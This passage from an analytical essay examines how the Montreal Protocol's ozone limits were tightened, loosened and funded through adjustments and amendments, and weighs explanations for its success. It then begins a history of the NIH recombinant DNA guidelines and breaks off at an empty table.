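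The parties have apparently never needed to vote on an adjustment. In 2007 developed and developing nations "reached consensus" on a faster schedule for one group of chemicals, according to remarks by President George W. Bush on EPA's page *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer*. When consensus fails, the parties usually leave the matter alone, and the existing text stays in force. At the November 2025 meeting, a group discussing chemicals that factories use up as raw material could not agree, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), and the parties put off another disputed item until the following year. In 2003 the parties deadlocked over exemptions for methyl bromide and called an extra meeting for the following March instead of forcing a decision.

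So in practice a few determined governments can delay a change for a long time. The possibility of a vote may still shorten the delay, because a government that expects to lose has a reason to bargain, but nobody can observe how often that has happened.

### Why a new chemical takes longer

The parties adopt amendments under the Vienna Convention, the Protocol's 1985 parent agreement, and each government then ratifies them separately. Amendments have generally taken effect after about twenty ratifications. The parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment at their London meeting in June 1990. The adjustments bound every party from March 1991. The amendment came into force in August 1992, and only 65 parties had ratified it by the end of July 1993, according to the Ozone Secretariat's handbook. A later adjustment to the limits on a chemical that the London amendment had added could bind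 only states that had accepted that chemical's listing.

The London Amendment gave states a reason to accept new limits. It treats a state that has not agreed to the limits on a chemical as a non-party for that chemical, and parties must stop trading the chemical with non-parties. A government could still refuse a new limit, but its importers could then buy the chemical only from other countries that had refused.

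Another weakness of a treaty that controls only listed substances is that firms may sell anything not on the list. The parties have never listed dichloromethane, a common solvent that contains chlorine and destroys some ozone, though its emissions have risen this century. Adjustments cannot add substances to the list or change definitions, such as the one that excludes raw-material use from "production".

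### Seven adjustments and five amendments

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* has a table listing adjustments from London in 1990 to Quito in 2018 alongside the amendments. The table covers hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses and destroy much less ozone, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and destroy no ozone.

| Adopted | Type | In force | Main content | Direction |
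|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | Adjustment | March 1991 | CFCs and halons: zero by 2000, in place of a 50% cut and a freeze | Tighter |
| London, June 1990 | Amendment | August 1992 | Adds ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform; creates the fund; changes the voting rule | Wider |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Adjustment | September 1993 | Zero by 1994 for halons and by 1996 for CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform | Tighter |
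| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Amendment | June 1994 | Adds HCFCs, methyl bromide and a group of bromine compounds | Wider |
| Vienna, December 1995 | Adjustment | August 1996 | Methyl bromide: zero by 2010 in developed countries. HCFCs: lower cap in developed countries, zero by 2040 in developing ones | Tighter |
| Montreal, September 1997 | Adjustment | June 1998 | Methyl bromide: zero by 2005 in developed countries, 2015 in developing ones | Tighter |
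| Montreal, September 1997 | Amendment | November 1999 | Requires licences for imports and exports | Wider |
| Beijing, December 1999 | Adjustment | July 2000 | Sets end dates for the extra CFCs, halons and methyl bromide that developed countries could make for developing ones | Tighter |
| Beijing, December 1999 | Amendment | February 2002 | Adds bromochloromethane; caps HCFC production | Wider |
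| Montreal, September 2007 | Adjustment | May 2008 | HCFCs: zero by 2030 in developing countries, in place of 2040; faster cuts in developed ones | Tighter |
| Kigali, October 2016 | Amendment | January 2019 | Adds HFCs | Wider |
| Quito, November 2018 | Adjustment | June 2019 | Permits more uses of the small HCFC allowance that remains after the phase-out | Looser |

For developed countries, the 2007 adjustment mainly raised the cut in HCFCs required by 2010, from 65% to 75%. The old schedule already required a 99.5% cut by 2020 and allowed the remaining 0.5% until 2030. The new schedule allowed the same 0.5% over that decade for servicing old equipment. FacilitiesNet's trade magazine article *MOP-19 Sets Accelerated Phaseout for HCFCs* described the deadline as moving from 2030 to 2020, which made the change sound larger than it was.

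Developing countries faced a much bigger change. In 1995, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, the parties asked them only to hold HCFC use at its 2015 level from 2016 and to stop in 2040. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6*, the 2007 agreement, required them to freeze HCFC use in 2013, cut it by 10% in 2015, 35% in 2020 and 67.5% in 2025, and stop in 2030 apart from a servicing allowance.

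The parties acted after HCFC production in developing countries surged. IISD (2008), a policy institute that follows treaty talks, linked the increase to an unintended incentive in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Its carbon-credit scheme paid factories to destroy HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, which made it profitable to produce more HCFC-22. The negotiators of 1995 could not have allowed for a subsidy under a treaty that did not yet exist. This kind of surprise is consistent with the forecast claim, and the parties corrected for it with an adjustment that bound all of them eight months after they adopted it.

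### The CFC deadline moves twice

The 1987 treaty set no end date for CFCs. Its final cut, to half of 1986 levels from July 1998, would go ahead unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. If the parties could not agree, the limit would therefore tighten by default. They never held that vote, because they replaced the schedule in 1990 and again in 1992. The table shows how much of the original five CFCs each version allowed a developed country to consume, as a share of its 1986 consumption.

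| Year | 1987 text | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80% | 80% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The 1987 text would have let a country use almost five years' worth of its 1986 CFC consumption between the start of 1994 and the end of 2000. The London schedule cut that to two and a quarter years' worth, and the Copenhagen schedule cut it to half a year's worth.

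Developing countries had ten extra years, but the parties did not apply every faster phase-out to them. In 1995 the parties decided to count the ten years from the dates set in London, so developing countries had to stop using CFCs in 2010 rather than 2006.

### What a cap leaves to producers

The treaty limits the "calculated level" of each group of chemicals. A country multiplies the mass of each chemical in the group by its ODP and adds the results:

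L = Σ (mᵢ × ODPᵢ)

The treaty counts consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and it caps both consumption and production. Suppose a country consumes 100 tonnes of CFC-12, a refrigerant with an ODP of 1.0, and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, a solvent for cleaning electronics with an ODP of 0.8. Its calculated level is 100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140 ODP-tonnes. A 50% cut leaves it with 70, which it can reach in many ways:

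| Choice | CFC-12 | CFC-113 | Calculated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 100 t | 50 t | 140 |
| Halve both | 50 t | 25 t | 70 |
| Give up CFC-113 entirely | 70 t | 0 t | 70 |
| Keep all the CFC-113 | 30 t | 50 t | 70 |

Any mix on the line m₁₂ + 0.8 m₁₁₃ = 70 meets the limit, so each tonne of CFC-12 that users give up allows another 1.25 tonnes of CFC-113. If a government gives its producers and importers tradable permits, as the United States did, the firms that find it hardest to switch buy permits from the others. The permit price guides their decisions, as the price of tin did in Hayek's example.

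The parties have widened this freedom over time. Under the 1987 text, a transfer of production allowances had to involve at least one country that had produced less than 25,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986. In London, the parties dropped that condition and let every party transfer any part of its allowance. The governments involved only have to notify the secretariat.

But a country can offset one chemical against another only within the same group. CFCs and halons have separate caps, so a country that cuts CFC-12 more than required cannot keep using a fire-fighting halon in exchange. This forces every sector to look for substitutes, and it rests on a central judgment that separate caps are worth the higher cost.

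The ozone-depleting potentials (ODPs) that the treaty uses to weight chemicals are also estimates. For many HCFCs the treaty gives a range, and countries must use the highest figure in it. In 1995 the parties lowered methyl bromide's ODP from 0.7 to 0.6, but this changed no country's required cut. Methyl bromide is the only chemical in its group, and each country's limit is a percentage of its own past use, so the weight cancels out. A correction changes what firms do only where a group contains several chemicals, because it changes how much of one they can swap for another.

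The parties count HFCs with the same formula, using global warming potentials in place of ODPs. The treaty's value for HFC-134a, a common refrigerant, is 1,430, which comes from a 2007 climate assessment. Later assessments revised it to 1,300 and then 1,530. The parties have kept 1,430, which introduces a modest error but keeps the accounts comparable from year to year.

### How the parties loosen a limit

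Exemptions make an early deadline easier to accept. When the treaty's parties brought the CFC deadline forward to 1996, they reserved the right to permit production for uses they agreed were essential. A use qualifies if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and no acceptable alternative is feasible. Asthma inhalers were the main case, because medical regulators had to approve each reformulated inhaler before patients could switch to it. The parties approved quantities for named countries on the technology panel's advice, and the last inhaler exemptions ended in the mid-2010s.

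The method was harder to apply to methyl bromide, which farmers used to sterilise soil before planting strawberries and tomatoes. In 1995 the parties agreed that developed countries would phase it out by 2010, except for "critical agricultural uses". In 1997 they brought the date forward to 2005 and widened the exception to "critical uses". Applicants had to show that losing the fumigant would significantly disrupt a market, that no feasible alternative existed and that research to find one was under way.

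The United States obtained exemptions for about 9,500 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2005, the first year of the ban, some of it from existing stocks. That was about 37% of its 1991 consumption, so American growers could use more than the country had been allowed to consume the year before, when the cap was 30%. The parties then cut the exemptions each year. Delegates praised the "significant reductions" they had made in 2007, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007). The last American exemption, for 2016, was for about 235 tonnes. Australia kept a small one for strawberry plants into the 2020s.

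Another methyl bromide exception has no expiry date. The treaty's limits exclude what exporters use for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment, such as fumigating timber or grain against pests. Nobody has to reapply each year, and consumption has stayed at very roughly 10,000 tonnes a year. Importing countries often require the treatment, so these uses may be harder to replace. But the comparison with critical uses is still useful, because growers had to justify those repeatedly and their use fell almost to nothing.

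The 2018 Quito adjustment is the only adjustment whose main effect was to loosen a limit. Under the earlier rules, developed countries could keep using HCFCs at 0.5% of their baseline through the 2020s, but only to service existing refrigerators and air conditioners. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties*, the parties added existing fire equipment, solvents for making rocket engines and medical sprays for burns. They also allowed themselves to approve essential uses, but did not raise the 0.5% ceiling. In 2007 they had promised to consider essential uses for developed countries by 2015. They agreed this small correction three years after that date, and it took effect half a year before the 2020 deadline.

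This record only partly answers the lock-in claim. The parties can relax limits every year for particular users who show a need, and they have done so. They have never taken a chemical off the list, although Article 2 allows it, but they have also never had evidence that gave them a strong reason to.

### The Kigali Amendment and its built-in reviews

Many HFCs trap hundreds or thousands of times more heat than carbon dioxide, weight for weight. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed in 2009 to bring them under the treaty, as The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) recounts. India, Saudi Arabia and others resisted for years, partly because HFCs were a climate problem and not an ozone problem. The parties adopted the amendment in October 2016. It came into force in January 2019, except for its rules on trade with non-parties, according to the Irish Treaty Series' *Amendment to the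 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2019). Those rules start in 2033.

Developed countries began with a 10% cut in their use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) in 2019 and must reach an 85% cut by 2036, though a few former Soviet states started more slowly. Most developing countries froze their use in 2024 and will cut it by 80% by 2045. India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states will freeze theirs in 2028 and reach an 85% cut in 2047.

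The negotiators expected to be wrong about some of this, so they scheduled reviews. The technology panel reviews the alternatives to HFCs every five years from 2022. For the group that freezes in 2028, the parties agreed to hold a technology review four or five years beforehand and to consider a two-year delay if the relevant industries had grown faster than a set threshold. This is close to a relaxation condition, though the parties only promised to consider the delay. They do not seem to have granted one. In October 2026 the Indian Express still gave 2028 as India's freeze date, and its article *No new clearances for HFC production in India after 2027* reported that the Indian government had told authorities to stop approving new or additional HFC production after 31 December 2027.

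Very hot countries have their own exemption for certain air conditioners. A country qualifies if its average peak temperature has exceeded 35°C for at least two months a year over ten years. In a 2018 decision, the parties recalled that they had also agreed to be flexible with countries that have to give up HCFCs before they have a workable substitute other than HFCs.

The baselines are a weaker part of the design. The 1987 treaty measured cuts against consumption in 1986, which governments could no longer change. Under Kigali, most developing countries measure cuts largely against their HFC use in 2020–2022, and the late group against 2024–2026. The parties chose both periods in 2016. They needed recent figures because demand for cooling was growing fast, but the choice let every government know in advance that using more HFCs in those years would raise its cap for decades.

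### Does revision by vote weaken consent?

A government that ratified the treaty in 1988 agreed to halve its CFC use, but by 1996 it had to stop using CFCs. Adjustments apply only to chemicals the treaty already lists, but they can tighten limits up to a complete ban. Article 18 forbids reservations, so a government cannot join the treaty and opt out of the adjustment procedure in Article 2(9). It can leave, but only a year after giving notice, while an adjustment normally binds six months after governments are notified. An outvoted state that gave notice immediately could therefore still be bound for half a year by a rule it opposed.

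States accepted this procedure when they ratified the treaty, and no state has been outvoted under it. This is only partly reassuring, because we know little about what would happen if one were. A large country might ignore a costly limit that it had voted against.

In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group argued that the parties' decisions on methyl bromide exemptions bound the US government in American courts. A federal appeals court ruled that the decisions were political commitments, partly to avoid the constitutional question of whether an international meeting could make American law. The decisions were not adjustments, which the treaty expressly calls binding. Congress had also instructed the EPA to speed up the US phase-out when the parties did.

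Developing countries' consent depends on money as much as on votes. In 2007 they accepted the faster HCFC schedule on the understanding that the Multilateral Fund would receive "stable and sufficient" funding. A developing country that cannot comply because the money or technology has not arrived may notify the secretariat, and the parties then suspend the compliance procedure against it while they consider the matter. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the fund received $965 million for 2024–2026 and that the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, estimated it would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for the next three years. At their November meeting the parties agreed on $695 million, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million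 tonnes of CO2* (2026). The agency's estimate may be high, but funding that falls by more than a quarter from one period to the next is hard to call stable. The cut gives developing countries a reason to distrust the next offer of funds in exchange for a faster schedule.

An amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, so each country decides when to be bound. India ratified the Kigali Amendment in 2021. Iran still had not in November 2026, though almost every other country had. That month, Tehran Times' *MOP38* (2026) reported that an Iranian official blamed the delay on American and Israeli attacks on Iran's infrastructure.

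### Can firms plan around a limit that moves?

Supporters of the treaty argue that it made the future easier for firms to predict. "Binding schedules gave manufacturers a reason to invest in substitutes," Durwood Zaelke, president of the Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development, told Mint for its *Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026), because they had "some certainty about when markets for the old chemicals would shrink". Zaelke campaigns for stronger limits, so he is not a neutral source on how manufacturers felt. Mostafa Tolba, the former UN environment chief who helped negotiate the treaty, called it a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to *Climate action whose time is here*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express.

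The amount of notice has varied. In November 1992 a refrigerator maker in a developed country was planning for a national CFC cap of 80% of the baseline in 1994. That month the parties lowered the cap to 25%, effective thirteen months later, and set a ban to begin three years and a month after the decision. They gave more time in later rounds. Developed countries had seven years' notice of the 2005 ban on methyl bromide, and developing countries had more than five years before the first new limit on HCFCs and 22 years before the ban. The 1992 schedule was a shock for anyone who had relied on the London dates, and the parties have not made so abrupt a change since.

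Firms could at least foresee the direction in which the limits would change. Apart from exemptions, every change to a phase-out date for a listed chemical has moved it earlier, so a firm that assumed the date would not be pushed back would rarely have been wrong. If the parties were as likely to loosen a limit as to tighten it, firms would find it harder to plan and might delay investing in substitutes, hoping for a looser limit.

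Firms would still have faced uncertainty if the treaty's limits had been fixed. Governments may set stricter limits than the Protocol requires, and the European Community ended most CFC production a year before the treaty's deadline. If the parties had kept the original 50% cut in CFCs as evidence of ozone loss grew, manufacturers would probably have faced several national bans with different dates.

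Firms could not easily foresee that the parties would restrict the chemicals that replaced CFCs. Those that moved from CFCs to HCFCs around 1990 faced a new cap by 1996. Those that moved to HFC-134a faced no required cut in developed countries until 2019, which probably gave them enough time to recover the cost of a production line. Scientists already knew that HFCs trap heat, which would have warned these firms, but the ozone treaty had no limit on warming to adjust.

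## What revision contributed to the recovery of the ozone layer

If every country had obeyed the 1987 limits but the parties had never tightened them, CFCs would have kept building up in the atmosphere for decades. The ozone layer's recovery therefore depended on the revisions. It is less clear whether governments kept agreeing to them because of the review procedure or because of money, trade and cheap substitutes.

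### Why a 50% cut was not enough

Scientists infer emissions from air measurements using the equation dB/dt = E − B/τ, where B is the amount of a gas in the atmosphere, E is its yearly emissions and τ is its lifetime. The same equation shows what a cut achieves. In 1987 the atmosphere held roughly 5.6 million tonnes of CFC-11, which has a lifetime of 52 years, so about 110,000 tonnes broke down each year while people released about 350,000. Halving emissions to 175,000 tonnes would still have added more than broke down, and the total would have grown toward 175,000 × 52 = 9.1 million tonnes, about 60% more than in 1987. Holding it steady would have taken a cut of about 70%, and CFC-12, which lasts for about a century, needed a deeper one. The 1987 text also let developing countries increase their use for ten years, so the world as a whole would not have achieved even a 50% cut.

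To compare whole sets of rules, scientists combine the gases into one number, equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC):

EESC = Σ n f C (chlorine gases) + 60 × Σ n f C (bromine gases)

Here n is the number of chlorine or bromine atoms in a molecule, f is the fraction of the gas that has broken down by the time the air reaches a given part of the stratosphere, and C is the gas's concentration near the ground a few years earlier. Bromine gets a weight of about 60 because each bromine atom destroys about 60 times as much ozone as a chlorine atom.

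Ross Salawitch and colleagues give projections of EESC in *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer*, a companion to the scientific panel's assessments. Harry Slaper and colleagues (1996) estimated skin cancer rates under three sets of rules in *Estimates of ozone depletion and skin cancer incidence to examine the Vienna Convention achievements*. The table also draws on the panel's 2010 assessment for the effect of the 2007 adjustment.

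| Rules | Projected chlorine (EESC) | Projected skin cancer rate |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | Nearly ten times its 1980 level by the mid-2050s | Up to four times as high by 2100 |
| 1987 text | Keeps growing, more slowly | Up to twice as high by 2100 |
| London, 1990 | Keeps growing, more slowly still | Not estimated |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Peaks around 2000, then falls | Peaks almost 10% higher, around 2060 |
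| 2007 adjustment | Returns to its 1980 level four or five years sooner | Not estimated |

Slaper estimated that the original 1987 limits would have prevented about two-thirds of the extra skin cancer expected in 2100, and that the revisions would prevent most of the rest. But under the 1987 limits alone, the rate would still have been rising then. Chlorine levels start to fall only under the Copenhagen rules, which came five years after the first limits and were based on evidence that the original negotiators did not have. Later revisions had much less effect.

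This comparison may give revision too much credit, because it assumes that nobody would have gone further than the 1987 text required. In March 1988 an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone had thinned over the northern mid-latitudes as well as Antarctica, and within two weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Some governments would surely have banned them too. However, the comparison also gives revision too little credit, because it assumes that every country would have joined and complied with the 1987 text. China and India joined only after the London meeting changed the voting rule and created a fund. How far the two errors cancel out is unknown.

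### Simulations of a world without the treaty

Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues (2009) simulated what the treaty prevented, in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* They used a model in which ozone, temperature and winds affect one another, and assumed that ozone-depleting gases would grow by 3% a year. The simulated world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The Antarctic hole lasted all year instead of appearing each spring. In the 2050s, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapsed because the air there had cooled enough for the reactions that now cause the Antarctic hole. By 2060, the ultraviolet radiation that causes sunburn had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

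In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* (2015), Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues fed observed weather into a model of atmospheric chemistry, so that the simulated years would differ from the real ones only in their levels of ozone-depleting chemicals. They found that without the treaty, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and the cold Arctic spring of 2011 would have produced a deep ozone hole there.

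The short-range result is more reliable than the long-range one. Growth of 3% a year from 1987 would multiply emissions almost ninefold by 2060, and it is hard to believe that governments would have done nothing for seventy years while the ozone layer disappeared. Without the treaty, they would more likely have agreed on a later, more expensive one or passed separate national bans. Both simulations also compare having no treaty with having the treaty as revised, so neither can show what the revisions added.

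### When the ozone layer should recover

Recovery usually means that ozone returns to its 1980 level. The scientific panel's 2022 assessment expected this by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a release from the World Meteorological Organization, the UN agency that co-sponsors the assessments. Levels of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere had by then fallen by about a third from their peak around 2000, relative to their levels before the hole appeared.

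A new assessment is replacing the 2022 one. Its executive summary is out and the core report is due at the end of 2026, according to the *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency. In November 2026, NASA and NOAA scientists gave a slightly later estimate for Antarctic recovery, the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

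A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to progress. According to WMO (2026), the 2025 hole was one of the weakest since 1992, and its peak ozone deficit was over 25% below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributed its size to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica, and noted that ozone inside the hole stayed higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s. Newman estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 3 to 5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

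The parties have also left one important rule unrevised, the exemption for chemicals that factories use up as raw material (feedstock). They exempted these chemicals because they assumed that factories would release only 0.5% of the amount produced and that production would decline, as *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (2026) recounts. Neither assumption held, and the resulting emissions could delay full recovery by about seven years, according to Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the delay at up to a decade when debris from spacecraft is included.

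A seven-year delay would be longer than the time the 2007 adjustment saved, although the two estimates come from different models. The 2022 assessment had already found that feedstock emissions were higher than expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). But an adjustment cannot remove the feedstock exclusion, and the parties' 2025 talks on it failed.

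### Four other explanations

Many scholars doubt that the revision procedure was what made the treaty work. Their explanations fit into a single inequality. A state gains by joining if

b + t(n) + f > c

where b is the benefit it gets from its own cuts, t(n) is the trade it would lose by staying out once n other states are in, f is any payment it receives, and c is the cost of giving up the chemicals. This is a simplification, but it shows that the explanations concern different parts of the same decision.

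The simplest explanation for the CFC cuts under the Montreal Protocol is that they cost little. Fewer than two dozen companies made nearly all the world's CFCs, so governments had few firms to persuade and could easily monitor them. Replacements already existed for some uses. American manufacturers had switched most spray cans to other propellants after a US ban in 1978, and countries that still used CFC sprays could do the same. Low cost explains the first 50% cut fairly well, but it explains the agreement to go to zero less well, because in 1987 nobody was selling a proven replacement for the CFCs in car air conditioners or for many of the CFC solvents. Parson's history suggests that firms developed these replacements partly because the limits were coming, in which case the low cost was a result of the treaty as well as a cause of it.

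Cass Sunstein (2007), an American legal scholar, emphasised national self-interest in *Montreal and Kyoto*. US government estimates from the 1980s put the cost to the United States of halving CFC use at about $21 billion. They put the benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths, at about $3.6 trillion if other countries complied and about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone. On those numbers, the country that used the most CFCs had no reason to wait for other countries to act. Sunstein contrasted this with the Kyoto Protocol, under which the United States expected to pay far more than it would gain.

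His account explains American leadership well but explains less about India, where CFC use was small but growing in 1987 and skin cancer was less urgent than other health problems. The benefit estimates also came from atmospheric models that had failed to predict the ozone hole, so a sceptic in 1987 could reasonably have doubted them.

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett emphasized the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Parties had to stop trading the listed chemicals with non-parties and stop importing products from them that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A trade ban usually hurts the country that imposes it, so other countries may not believe the threat. Barrett argued that this one was credible because without it CFC factories could have moved to non-parties and sold their output back, undoing the cuts. The threat also grew as more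 countries joined. A country outside the treaty lost little trade when few states were in, but it lost most of its customers once the largest markets had joined. South Korea, which exported electronics and appliances, joined in 1992, and many accounts credit the trade rules.

Nearly every country joined, so the parties rarely had to carry out the threat. Barrett's theory predicts this outcome, but the outcome also makes the theory hard to test, because there are few holdouts whose losses anyone can measure.

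The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries the extra cost of switching away from ozone-depleting substances, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory to a new gas. In 1990 the parties planned to give it $160 million over three years, rising to $240 million if China and India joined. It has since provided more than $4 billion, including $150 million that it agreed in 1999 to pay for closing China's CFC factories. Russia could not meet the 1996 ban after the Soviet Union collapsed, so several donor governments paid, outside the fund, to close its production lines, which shut in 2000.

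Developing countries may find the latest offer less persuasive. The parties did not follow the advice of their own technology panel, agreeing on $695 million for 2027–2029, little more than half the panel's lowest estimate of need. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) attributes the estimate to the panel, although KT Press attributed it to a campaign group. Ozone Secretariat reported that only $360 million of the $695 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years.

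### The argument that review was decisive

Gráinne de Búrca, Robert Keohane and Charles Sabel (2014) used the Protocol as one of their main cases in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, which describes a way to govern when nobody knows the solution at the start. Participants agree on a broad problem and an open-ended goal, leave implementation to people with local knowledge, require them to report their results, and regularly revise the goals and methods after peers review those results. The method needs agreement on the basic aim, cooperation from people outside government, and what Sabel calls a penalty default, an outcome so unattractive that participants would rather solve the problem than let talks fail.

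Sabel and the political scientist David Victor developed the argument in *Fixing the Climate* (2022). They argue that the prospect of a ban and lost trade made it risky for firms to do nothing, and that the committees then worked out, sector by sector, what could replace CFCs and how soon. They reject the view that the ozone problem was easy because substitutes were ready. They also argue that climate negotiators copied the treaty's targets and timetables but overlooked this problem-solving.

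This explanation is the most direct answer to Hayek, because on this account the centre did not need to know the solution when it set the limit. It also explains why the parties kept choosing stricter limits and how they knew which cuts were possible, whereas trade restrictions and payments explain only why a state would join.

However, the penalty default in this account is largely Barrett's trade threat, so the account does not show that review would have worked without one. The timing also fits the account poorly, because DuPont announced its withdrawal from CFCs in 1988, a year before the treaty's assessment panels produced their first reports. DuPont acted on evidence from a scientific review outside the treaty, although it could already see from the 1987 limits which way the rules were heading.

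### Comparisons inside the treaty

All these influences were present at once in a single treaty, so no comparison can isolate any of them completely. Comparing some of the many chemicals the treaty covers still helps.

Users of CFC solvents and airlines using halon 1301 faced the same trade rules and similar committees. The solvent users found replacements within a few years, but airlines still lack a replacement for halon 1301 after more than thirty. The difference was mostly due to the chemistry and the demands of aviation safety. Review could speed up the search for a substitute but could not guarantee its success.

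The parties set no limit on feedstocks, so factories had much less reason to cut their emissions, although the panels kept reporting the problem. This suggests that review has little effect unless the parties also set a limit.

HFCs are the best test of the explanations based on trade and national self-interest. Cutting them slows global warming, which benefits the whole world, so a country that acts alone gains little. The Kigali Amendment's trade restrictions do not start until 2033, yet 164 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment by September 2025, according to WMO. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and almost all parties met their first targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The fund had approved first-stage plans for 91 countries, worth $174.5 million.

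Neither large gains from acting alone nor trade bans already in force can explain that. Review, trust built up over thirty years, the fund, and chemical companies already selling newer refrigerants may each have helped. A country might also have joined early because it expected the 2033 restrictions. The fall in 2024 is only one year's data, and some importers may have stocked up before the freeze, which would make the drop look larger than it was.

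### If a technology has no ready substitute

The explanations differ most about a technology that nobody yet knows how to replace.

| Explanation | What to expect without a ready substitute |
|---|---|
| Few producers and available substitutes | Governments agree to limit only the uses they can already do without, and then stop. |
| Gains from acting alone | States that expect large harm to themselves set limits anyway. Others free-ride unless someone pays them. |
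| Trade restrictions | States join only if losing trade hurts more than losing the technology, which is unlikely when the technology is itself a major source of wealth. |
| Multilateral Fund | Payments have to cover everything a country gives up, so the bill may grow beyond what donors will pay. |
| Repeated review | A believable limit starts a search, and committees tighten the rules as answers arrive. If the search fails, the limit stays loose or fills up with exemptions. |

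Halon 1301 in aircraft comes closest to this situation, and the substitutes explanation fits its history best. It is not quite a fair test of repeated review, because airlines have so far avoided a real shortage by using recycled gas.

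## How the recombinant DNA rules were loosened

NIH issued its guidelines on recombinant DNA in 1976 to guard against a danger that nobody had observed, and by mid-1981 it had exempted most of the experiments they covered. The guidelines therefore test the lock-in claim better than the ozone treaty does, because the treaty's parties seldom had evidence for loosening a limit.

### What scientists feared

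A recombinant DNA experiment usually starts with a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries in addition to its chromosome. The scientist uses an enzyme to cut open the ring and to cut up DNA from another organism, such as a frog, then mixes the two. Some of the rings close again with a piece of frog DNA inside. Bacteria take up these rings and copy them whenever they divide, so a single bacterium can grow into a clone, a population of identical cells that all carry the foreign piece. The result is still almost entirely a bacterium, because the foreign DNA usually adds less than one part in a thousand, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), a history by an NIH official.

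Biologists first reported the recombinant DNA technique in 1972. Within four years they had put genes from toads and fruit flies into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). Biologists knew *E. coli* better than almost any other organism, but it also lives in the human gut. A laboratory worker might swallow bacteria carrying a gene for a toxin, for resistance to an antibiotic, or for part of a virus that causes tumours. Those bacteria might pass the gene to other gut bacteria, and the worker might then infect other people. Biologists had not seen this happen but could not rule it out.

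At a conference in the summer of 1973, biologists voted to raise the possible hazards of recombinant DNA with the US National Academy of Sciences. The academy formed a committee under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. In July 1974 its members published a letter in leading journals asking scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, mainly those that would give bacteria new toxins or drug resistance, or put DNA from tumour viruses into them. The pause was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to stop the molecules spreading. They also asked NIH to set up a committee to oversee experiments on the risks and write guidelines. The pause had no legal force, but scientists apparently kept to it.

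The committee also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 people came, including 52 scientists from abroad, 16 reporters and four lawyers. They recommended ending the pause for most experiments, provided that laboratories matched their containment to the estimated hazard, and postponing a few others. They also developed the idea of biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

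### Barriers against a hazard nobody had seen

NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee first met the day after Asilomar. In December 1975 its members compared three drafts line by line and voted on each item. Donald Fredrickson, then the director of NIH, calls this "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure" in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. He held a public hearing on the draft before issuing the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

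NIH admitted in its environmental statement that there was little experience to go on, so its confidence in the rules rested on scientists' judgment. The committee therefore set containment levels high at first, to be lowered only when substantial new information justified it (Singer, 1977, *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*). The ozone negotiators, by contrast, started with a cut that turned out to be too small.

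The guidelines defined four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment, the latter for K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli*.

| Level | What it involved |
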